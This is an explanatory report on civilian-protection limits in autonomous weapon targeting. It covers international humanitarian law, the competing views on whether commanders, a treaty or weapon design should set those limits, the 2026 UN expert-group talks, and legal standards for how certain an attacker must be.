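# Civilian-protection limits in autonomous weapon targeting: how they are set, relaxed and answered for

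## How an autonomous weapon comes to strike, and the law that protects civilians

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a human has activated it. The US Navy has used one since 1980. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. Such guns put few civilians in danger because they fire at missiles and aircraft in places where civilians are mostly absent. Better sensors and machine learning now let weapons search for guns and vehicles on land, among farms, roads and houses. An armed force that launches such a weapon must decide beforehand what it may hit, where, for how long, and how closely an object must match a target description before the weapon fires. States, lawyers and commanders disagree about who should set these limits and who may loosen them.

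Most definitions use similar words. The US Department of Defense, in its directive on the subject, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, both use almost exactly the one above. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* also describes the mechanism. Sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radio signal, and software compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of target. A match triggers the strike. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not know in advance which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

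The definition of an autonomous weapon is less clear for borderline systems. A draft text of June 2026 from the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons excludes any system for which the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets, so it does not cover a missile that homes in on one radar chosen by the pilot. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, but the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, excludes them because a mine reacts to whoever steps on it and does not choose between possible targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, even writes that nobody can agree on what the term means.

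Decision-support software, by contrast, recommends targets or strikes to a human, who decides whether to attack. Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly checks, for example, whether a flagged telephone number matches a given address, and then proposes a target. Unlike these systems, an autonomous weapon applies force, so it is subject to all the rules on weapons in the law of armed conflict. In practice the difference can be small, and Sari notes that some decision-support systems leave the operator little to do except confirm the recommendation.

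### A strike that people decide step by step

Suppose an infantry company at the edge of a village comes under fire from a self-propelled gun, which is a cannon on a tracked vehicle. The company asks for fire support, meaning artillery, missile, drone or air strikes that help ground forces. The next step depends on whether anyone already knew about the gun.

If headquarters did know, the gun may have gone through the planned targeting cycle. NATO's version, which Sari describes from the alliance's doctrine, filters possible targets in stages. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, decides which kinds of target may enter the process. Intelligence staff look for candidates, describe each one in a folder and judge what it contributes to the enemy's operations. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent. A validation review then determines whether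 the candidate is a lawful target and whether hitting it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. The review can also place an object on a restricted list or a no-strike list. Planners match weapons to the remaining targets and assess the expected harm to civilians, and the joint force commander approves a ranked list, which amounts to an order to the units below.

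Even after a target has been validated, the crew that fires must obtain positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that what is in front of it is the lawful target. Validation relies on a target folder that is sometimes weeks old. An enemy headquarters may have since left its building, which may again be an ordinary civilian one.

Forces use the fast cycle for a gun that nobody knew about. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and NATO inserts "exploit" before the last. A drone crew or the company's own observer finds the gun, then fixes it by establishing where it stands and what it is. They track it without a break, because if they lose sight of it they have to identify it again before anyone may fire. In the "target" step, someone estimates the civilian harm and checks the rules of engagement, and the officer with authority approves or refuses the strike.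 An aircraft, a battery or a drone engages, and observers assess the result. The legal and practical checks are the same as in the planned cycle, but one small cell may perform all of them in quick succession.

An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, by writers who served in military operations, describes the checks in more detail. US forces begin a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects, by working out the radius within which the chosen warhead could do damage. If civilians or houses are inside it, the staff may try to reduce the harm by switching to a guided bomb, delaying its fuze so that it bursts inside the building and the walls contain the fragments, bringing the aircraft in from another direction, or shifting the aim point. If civilians are still at risk, the staff estimate how many people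 the strike may kill or injure. That estimate helps determine whether the attack can go ahead and how senior an officer must approve it. In the article's example, two expected deaths might move the decision from a targeting team to a one-star general.

When a company under fire has no time for this, the joint terminal attack controller, the specialist who directs aircraft from the ground, can make a shortened "field" estimate. The writers admit that civilians are most at risk when there is little time to deliberate. They also warn that these procedures come mostly from counter-insurgency campaigns, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength.

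### The same strike with an autonomous weapon

Suppose instead that nobody knows where the gun is and the supporting unit has no drone crew to spare. The unit launches a weapon that searches the ground beyond the village for self-propelled guns.

The simplest real example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles until it detects something to attack). It flies to an area its operators have defined and listens for radar emissions for up to two and a half hours. It compares each emission with a library of hostile air-defence signals and dives at the radar if they match. If the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People make the important choices before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how certain a match must be.

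A self-propelled gun gives off no such signal, so a weapon has to recognise it by appearance. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, compares what its camera registers with features learned from examples of a target type. In standard use, the pilot still assigns one target to each bomb. Rafael says that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find that target, and has mentioned automatic choice of a second target as a possible upgrade. Sari imagines a weapon of this type that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, with no individual target assigned. People would choose and validate the categories, build the profiles, set the required certainty and decide what takes priority. The weapon would detect objects, classify them, rank the matches, track one and confirm it before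 impact.

The difference between the two weapons matters for civilians because a hostile radar's emissions make it a target, while a learned shape only suggests that an object is one. The accuracy of a weapon that relies on shape therefore depends on how reliably the shape indicates a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over. Families fleeing the fighting may drive trucks of the same shape, and classing one of those as a military target would be a false alarm.

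The machine now performs most steps of the fast cycle. Human approval and the casualty estimate now come just before activation, when a human launches the weapon or switches it on, instead of just before impact. The table shows each limit in both versions of the strike.

| Limit | When people decide each strike | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Commander's guidance, validation and the no-strike list | The target profiles that the weapon carries |
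| Area | Rules of engagement and the known position of the target | The boundary of the search zone |
| Duration | Identification lapses if the crew loses the target | The time until the weapon lands, switches off or destroys itself |
| Target threshold | A person's reasonable certainty | The confidence that a match must reach |
| Civilian-detection threshold | An observer sees a civilian and calls off the strike | The confidence that a civilian is present at which the weapon must hold fire |
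| Casualty estimate | One target, at a known place and time | All the strikes the weapon might make, estimated before activation |
| Human approval | Each strike | Activation, and afterwards only a chance to stop the weapon, if a working link exists |

Let *m* be an autonomous weapon's confidence that an object matches the target profile, and *c* its confidence that a civilian is present. With a target threshold *T* and a civilian-detection threshold *C*, the weapon may strike only if *m* ≥ *T* and *c* < *C*. Raising *T* or lowering *C* protects civilians. A weapon can have a target threshold without a civilian-detection threshold. For example, a seeker that registers only radar emissions may identify a radar perfectly but cannot detect the people who live beside it.

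Limits on target type, area and time reduce what the weapon can encounter, so they still help when its recognition is poor. Armed forces have relied heavily on these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these constraints loosening as militaries invest in swarms and loitering munitions and widen the range of targets.

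As far as the evidence shows, nobody has yet handed the whole targeting process to a deployed weapon. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability in 2020, but Sari points out that this account does not establish that the drones developed and validated targets themselves. He thinks a deployed weapon lacks the computing power, network access and judgement about sources needed for the full cycle. The realistic case is the narrower one above, in which people choose a category of target and the weapon picks the individual target.

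### What the law requires

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Three duties matter most for targeting.

The first rule is distinction, which allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy tank meets this test by its nature, while a civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front meets it by its use, and only for as long as that use lasts. In case of doubt, the treaty presumes that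 a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not being used for military purposes. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio for comparing these two unlike things. The attacker must make the comparison beforehand, so a lawyer who reviews the strike later looks at what the attacker expected or should have expected, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Just Security concedes that the comparison is highly subjective and regards the duty to take precautions as the better protection on the battlefield.

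Article 57 sets out that duty. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must pick the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

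The precautions a commander must take depend on what "feasible" means. Canada, in a declaration recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, reads it as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account military as well as humanitarian considerations. Canada adds that nobody may judge commanders on information that came to light afterwards. So a commander who needs the only available drone elsewhere may not have to use it to check one target. The company at the edge of the village can be expected to take fewer precautions because it is under fire, but it still may not target civilians.

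These duties are harder to perform with an autonomous weapon, because the person responsible for them does not know the particular target. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess at activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, including under changes they can reasonably foresee. If civilian vehicles in the search zone could foreseeably trigger a weapon meant for troop carriers, launching it would be an indiscriminate attack. On this reading, a launch cannot be lawful without the limits on type, area and duration. Sari disputes that verification can end at activation, since the weapon has not yet picked its target.

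Several major military powers are not parties to the treaty. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it without ratifying; India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. Russia, China, Britain and France are among its 175 parties. The core duties still bind non-parties as customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC's list of customary rules covers distinction in Rules 1 and 7, the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Rules 11 to 13, proportionality in Rule 14 and precautions in Rules 15 to 21. The writers in Just Security, who defend US practice, accept that the main targeting rules are customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. But they describe it as still contentious whether attackers must presume a person is a civilian when in doubt, as the treaty requires of its parties.

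### Law, policy and settings

A limit on a strike can belong to any of three layers, and arguments about "relaxing the limits" go wrong when people confuse those layers.

No commander may waive the legal limits on targeting. Urgency can change which precautions are feasible, and a greater military advantage can change how much civilian harm is excessive, because the rules depend on circumstances. But no officer of any rank can authorize an attack on civilians, and under Article 51 a force must still meet its obligations to civilians when its enemy violates the law.

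The next layer is policy and rules of engagement, which may be stricter than the law. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, told his officers to limit air strikes on residential compounds, including strikes that the law might have allowed. A restricted target list may permit an attack on a lawful target only at night, when fewer civilians are nearby. From 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that its counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would not kill or injure civilians. The authority that imposes such a restriction can also lift it, which returns the force to the legal minimum.

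Some terms cover both legal requirements and policy. Positive identification carries out the legal duty to verify a target, but Just Security reports that the United States has extended it, as a matter of policy, to checking whether civilians are present. An order that drops the requirement for positive identification might therefore remove a precaution that goes beyond the law or the verification that the law demands, depending on which part it drops.

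The last layer consists of technical settings: the profiles in the library, the boundary on the map, the timer, and the two thresholds. Engineers and operators can change these settings, sometimes in seconds. A setting has no legal status of its own, and the same target threshold may be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a village. Overrides also happen in this layer. An override is a human decision to set aside a limit that would otherwise stop a strike, or to stop a strike that the system would make. Software may accept an override that the rules of engagement forbid or block a strike that the law allows.

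Four questions remain in dispute. Can civilian protection be set as a number, either a confidence score or a count of expected deaths, when the legal tests are doubt and excessive harm? Who may relax which limits when soldiers are under fire? Does a human check still protect anyone if the person checking has a few seconds and sees only what the software displays? If the weapon matches a tractor to the profile of a self-propelled gun and kills the family on it, who answers for the deaths: the operator, the commander, the developer or the state?

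## Three views on who should set the limits

Most people who address these questions start from a view about who should set the limits. The United States, Russia and Turkey would leave the limits to commanders and their governments, under existing law. The ICRC and a majority of the states in the relevant UN talks want a treaty with limits that no commander can lift. A smaller group of engineers and philosophers would build the protection into the weapon, so that it holds fire when it detects something it must not hit. The three views overlap a good deal. Their supporters all accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons, but disagree about whether that law is enough.

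### Commanders decide, under existing law

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argue that states wrote the law of armed conflict to balance winning the war against limiting the harm it does to people, and that the law does not require a fair fight. In their view, a new weapon has to comply with the rules that strike this balance, and misreading those rules to justify a ban upsets the balance.

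On their reading, existing law already does much of what supporters of a ban want. It would outlaw some conceivable autonomous weapons outright and severely limit the use of others. The rest are like rifles or bombs, whose use is unlawful only when it breaks the rules on attacks.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) gives an example of why a weapon's use might matter more than the device itself. An anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for armoured vehicles. Whether a commander may launch it depends on whether construction vehicles are likely to be in the area, how badly the force needs to destroy the enemy's tanks, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available. If destroying the tanks is critical and there is no better weapon, the launch may be lawful even though it puts some civilians at risk. Neither the weapon's designer nor a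 diplomat drafting a treaty ten years earlier can know these circumstances.

US policy rests on the same reasoning. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that "appropriate" deliberately sets no fixed level. The right amount varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system that defends against drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

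At the UN, US delegates add that existing law already demands human judgement wherever it matters. They say a fixed standard would also handicap their forces against enemies who observe none. In March 2026 they rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An inspector can test whether a person has control over a weapon before it goes to war, but an investigator can only reconstruct afterwards whether someone acted in good faith and with care.

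Turkey went further on the evening of 4 September 2026, when the UN expert group had almost finished its report. Its delegate read a long reservation into the record, which a United Nations transcript gives in full. Turkey holds that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also interprets "must" in the text as binding each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. The delegate added that the group's work should never serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

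Schmitt and Thurnher also have military reasons for keeping the limits loose. Flying one remotely piloted aircraft can take scores of people, and they cite an estimate of at least 55 for a Predator. An enemy can jam or hack the link to the operator, which makes a weapon that waits for approval over that link useless. Humans may also be too slow for the pace of future fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher expected these pressures to make the United States stop having a human make each lethal targeting decision.

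Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage. That argument is weaker now. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war in Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Activists cited in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that forces have already used drones that strike targets independently, though only in a few places. Schmitt and Thurnher also warned that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons turn out to do less harm than the weapons they replace, an argument that does not depend on when it was made.

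The weakness of this view is that civilians' protection depends on how well people apply a flexible standard. Mako and Al-Thani think the US model may offer real operational flexibility, but they doubt that it can last without minimum review procedures, more understandable systems, and tighter control over high-risk functions. Without these, they warn, it could become "more formal than substantive".

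"Existing law" also means different things to different commanders. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its delegate declined to accept that the UN text reflects settled customary law. American writers in Just Security consider it unsettled whether an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Two commanders who both follow existing law might therefore set different thresholds on the same weapon.

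### A treaty decides

The ICRC also starts from context but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, and can do so only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. Armed forces mostly observe such limits today, but largely by choice, so they can abandon them when a war goes badly.

The ICRC proposes to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon completely:

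- **Unpredictable weapons.** These are weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC is particularly worried about machine learning that lets a weapon change how it works after activation.
- **Weapons that target people.** The ban would cover weapons designed to attack people directly and weapons that a force uses in that way.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within these limits:

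- **Targets.** A force could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.
- **Area, duration and scale.** The treaty would restrict where a weapon operates, for how long, and on what scale.
- **Situation.** A force could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision.** A human would have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

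The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turns two of these proposals into treaty language. The ban on targeting people would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a description that also fits landmines. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person.

Several of the ICRC's reasons for the ban on targeting people concern errors. A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may be wounded or surrendering when it arrives, and the law forbids attacking him in either case. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which this risk would not be significant. It also expects such weapons to spread. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

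Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, gave a different kind of reason in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). She calls it a moral red line for an algorithm to determine life and death, and says better technology cannot resolve her objection. Someone who rejects this red line still has to address the case of the surrendering soldier.

Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature guards against changes of use. If an army uses a civilian bus to carry troops and then returns it, a weapon searching for buses of that description may hit it when it is carrying civilians again. A tank does not change status in this way, so a match with a tank's profile remains evidence of a military target for longer.

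These rules would forbid some launches that the present law allows, and the ICRC describes them as additions to it. In the example of the company under fire, the self-propelled gun is military by nature, so it meets the rule on targets. But the search zone beyond the village contains farms and houses, so the launch breaks the rule on situations. The company would have to wait for a drone crew or rely on a strike that people decide step by step. An enemy who knew the rule could also park its guns beside houses to prevent such launches. That would violate the enemy's duties to civilians, but it would still block the launch.

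Supporters of a treaty point to weapons that states prohibited before they had spread. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 prohibited certain exploding bullets, and a later protocol prohibited blinding lasers. For anti-personnel mines, states first tried restrictions and precautions, then moved to a full ban. Schmitt and Thurnher, however, think that campaigns against particular weapons tend to lose touch with both law and military reality, and that this helped to keep the United States out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty can stop a commander from relaxing a limit only if the commander's state has joined it.

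### The weapon's design decides

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this view in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers sometimes shoot civilians because they fear that hesitating could get them killed. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait, move closer for a better look, and let the other side fire first. It also does not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin designed software that blocks any shot that would break rules stored in the machine, though a human can override it. He does not expect such a machine to be perfect and asks only that it behave better than human soldiers.

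The argument is strongest when the enemy threatens only the weapon itself. If it is unclear whether a vehicle is a military target, an armed drone can fly lower to check, and its owner risks losing only the drone. The argument is weaker for fire support, where delay endangers other people. While the drone makes a second pass, the enemy gun keeps shelling the company at the edge of the village, and the soldiers calling for help again create pressure to fire early.

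Engineers can also test limits that are built into a weapon's design. They can run the same software through thousands of scenes, count its false alarms, correct a fault and copy the correction to every weapon of the type. They can't test and correct soldiers this way. But test results hold only for conditions that resemble the tests, and new conditions keep arising in war.

Two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, ask less of the machine in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), where they propose "minimally just" weapons. The software in such a weapon looks only for things that nobody may attack, such as a vehicle displaying the red cross or a person who is clearly surrendering, and holds fire when it finds one. It does not have to work out who may be attacked, which would take a great deal of judgement. The same safeguard could go into a missile that a human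 has aimed. But its coverage is narrow, so it would miss a family in an unmarked truck. An enemy could also exploit it by illegally painting red crosses on ammunition lorries.

Wood's argument about use supports the case for commanders. His article also contains the most detailed recent claims about what machines can recognise. He argues that in a war between regular armies, distinction is mostly simple object recognition, such as identifying a tank, a bunker or a fighter aircraft. Enemy soldiers wear uniforms, which he says machines can already match.

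Wood argues that machines do not have to read soldiers' intentions, which critics say they cannot do, because the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. Soldiers do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by hoisting a white flag, and aircraft do it by waggling their wings. Wood says that machines can recognise such patterns reliably and that some existing autonomous platforms already do.

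Wounded soldiers are a harder case. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench with a pilot overhead. The infantry can hear a man screaming and see that he has dropped his rifle. The pilot can do neither, and the law does not hold him to the infantry's standard. Wood concludes that a method of attack does not become illegal merely because it makes an enemy's condition hard to judge. That may well be right under existing law, but it does not answer the ICRC, which wants the new rules because it thinks the existing ones leave such people exposed.

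Wood also limits his claims. His easy cases come from wars in which both sides wear uniforms and use recognisable equipment. He deals separately with wars against fighters who look like civilians, because the cues a machine depends on are missing there. Many recent wars have been wholly or partly of this kind.

Somebody also has to decide which limits go into the software and who can change them later. If a unit can switch off a built-in safeguard from a menu, the commander still controls the limit. If only the manufacturer or the defence ministry can switch it off, national policy or a treaty has to set the rules about who holds that power.

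### Where states stand

States have argued about these limits mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that their chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept revising.

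The July 2026 draft report of the GGE on LAWS omitted the limits that the ICRC wants most. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, would still have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The draft report had no such restriction and no ban on targeting people. It did prohibit weapons whose effects a force cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. Human Rights Watch (2026), in comments published on the last day of the talks, urged states to keep two other measures from the draft: assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

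Delegates reached consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but the official date of adoption is Friday 4 September because the chair proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethics, and to the design and development of weapons. The changes also narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* confirms that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement.

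States did agree that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. The chair described the outcome a few days later, in remarks recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the text specifies how people exercise this control and judgement, sets out measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, includes provisions on responsibility, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This last requirement keeps, in weaker form, some of what the words "predictability" and "explainability" had covered.

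Both the chair and the Turkish delegate used the phrase "control and human judgement" to describe the text. In that order, "human" modifies only "judgement". Human Rights Watch had asked for it to apply to both, and the United States had refused "human control" in March. In its reservation, Turkey also mentioned a paragraph that, in its view, still permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This suggests that some form of the rule on changing those parameters survived.

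The chair also recorded the group's understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group took the exclusion for targets that people determine themselves, already in the June draft, to cover a particular enemy formation they have picked out, but not a category whose members the weapon finds. The definition would therefore cover a munition that searches the fields for any self-propelled gun, but not one sent against a battery that a drone has just filmed.

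Few were satisfied with the report, but everyone could accept it. Austria's delegate called it "quite below our expectations" and complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Russia welcomed it, while repeating that it sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The Russian delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages for compliance with the law, which is close to Arkin's argument. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Lieber Institute, presents the final report as little more than a restatement of existing law. If that is right, the report changes little for commanders.

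Support for a treaty is nevertheless broad. By September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted for a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The ICRC gave that figure in a statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The total was almost the same in 2023, when 164 states backed the committee's first resolution on the subject, though the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* shows that this earlier resolution asked only for a report and for states' views. Russia and India voted against the 2023 resolution, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained. The committee decides by majority, and its resolutions are not binding.

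The convention's members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop".

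Early on 21 November, delegates announced a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to find a way to deliver what the 163 had asked for. States could negotiate outside the convention, where no single state has a veto, but the main producers of these weapons could then stay away, as the United States did from the landmine treaty. Russia has already said that work in any other forum would be counterproductive.

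Until states agree on binding rules, governments and commanders set the limits under existing law, which is what the United States, Russia and Turkey argued for. The table compares the three views on the four disputed questions.

| Disputed question | Commanders decide | A treaty decides | The weapon's design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a number protect civilians? | It can help, but no single threshold suits every weapon and mission | Not by itself; limits on target, place and time must come first | Largely, if tests show that the weapon recognises targets and protected people at least as well as soldiers do |
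| Who may relax a limit? | The commander or government that set it, down to the legal minimum | Nobody may go below the treaty's limits; commanders may adjust anything stricter | The software blocks the shot, unless its design allows an override |
| Does a human check work when time is short? | The amount of checking should vary with the threat; a fast defence may need little | Only if the supervisor can really intervene in time; otherwise the force should not use the weapon | It matters less, because the weapon can hold fire without being told to |
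| Who answers for wrongful deaths? | Commanders and operators, and those who design or approve the weapon | The commander, because nobody can hold a machine accountable | Those who launch the weapon or override its safeguards; designers' liability is less settled |

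## How certain must an attacker be, and can that be settled before launch?

As long as existing law leaves the limits to commanders, civilians' protection depends on how certain that law requires an attacker to be. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker in doubt must presume civilian status, and Article 57 requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target first. A commander who has done so but remains in serious doubt still has no right to fire.

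The diplomats who negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977 argued about the wording but did not specify how much doubt should rule out an attack. They also rejected a draft under which planners "shall ensure" that their targets were military, because Britain and others thought nobody could meet such an absolute duty in war. An attacker who checks a target properly but turns out to be wrong has therefore not necessarily broken the law.

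States have filled the gap with different standards, which Sari collects. Britain gives someone the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. At the strict end, an ICRC commentary on the treaty would require planners to seek more information even when the doubt is slight. Many military lawyers reject that standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. An observer who is 60% sure that a truck carries shells could call in a strike under the Norwegian rule, but probably not under the French one.

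"Reasonable certainty" is also the standard for positive identification. US forces adopted it for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, to give soldiers a version of the rule on distinction that they could apply. A positive identification does not guarantee that the target is lawful. Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that a formal positive identification may rest on a single intelligence source that shows nothing about an object's military status.

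### Certainty that varies with the stakes

The American military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) doubt that any fixed level of certainty could be right. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, they argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They borrow the idea from proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify more civilian harm than a small one. They also object to the word "positive" in "positive identification" because it suggests a single threshold that the law does not contain.

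They express the comparison as a formula, which looks like this in simpler notation. Let *A* be the value of the military effect the attacker wants, and *H* the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be civilian. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right, *k* the probability that the weapon destroys what it hits, and *n* the degree to which that destruction would bring about the effect. The attack is justified if

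*A* × *p* × *k* × *n* > *H* × (1 − *p*) × *k*

Their example is a strike on a building thought to hold an insurgent commander. Live video of him walking in gives a higher *p* than an informant's report from several days ago. A concrete building lowers *k*, since he may survive. If the group can replace him within days, *n* is low, unless the attacker only needs a few days of confusion. For objects, *k* can differ between the two sides, because a bomb chosen for a hardened bunker is even more certain to destroy an ordinary house mistaken for one.

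When *k* is the same on both sides, it cancels, and the condition becomes *p* > *H* / (*H* + *nA*). If *n* is 1 and the possible harm and the military value weigh the same, the attacker must be more than 50% sure. If the harm weighs three times as much, the attacker must be more than 75% sure. A self-propelled gun shelling an infantry company has a higher *A* than the same gun parked far behind the front, so the attacker needs less certainty to strike it.

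If the target is worth nine times the possible harm, the formula allows a strike whenever the chance that the object is military exceeds 10%, so it can permit an attack on an object that is almost certainly civilian. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, and it would break the Norwegian rule. Schmitt and Schauss agree that speculation can never justify an attack, but they do not say how much certainty beyond speculation is required.

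Other scholars require more certainty. Adil Haque would allow an attack only if the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweighs the evidence that he is not. Above that minimum, the certainty he requires rises steeply as the target becomes less important, because he considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare someone who may go on to kill. Geoffrey Corn proposes a tiered standard modelled on the American law of police searches. It is lowest for enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional battle, higher for objects that normally have a civilian use, and highest for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting.

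The claim that the required certainty varies with the circumstances is well supported. Even the ICRC, in guidance from 2009, told attackers to consider the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do to their own forces and to protected people. There is much less support for the claim that the required certainty may fall below 50 percent.

Schmitt and Schauss call their ideas tentative and warn against using the formula mechanically, because nobody can put exact figures on military value or human harm. A commander can decide without exact figures, but whoever sets an autonomous weapon's target threshold has to choose a number before launch, for an object that nobody has seen, without knowing whether it will be firing during the attack or who will be next to it. Corn's tiers, one for each type of target, would be easier to load into a weapon, but they would not solve this problem.

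### When the check has to be complete

The ICRC wants commanders to assess every possible strike at activation because the law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Since nobody has to intervene after activation, the ICRC considers the attack to begin then, even if the weapon takes two hours to find a target. It cites as a precedent the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when somebody steps on it.

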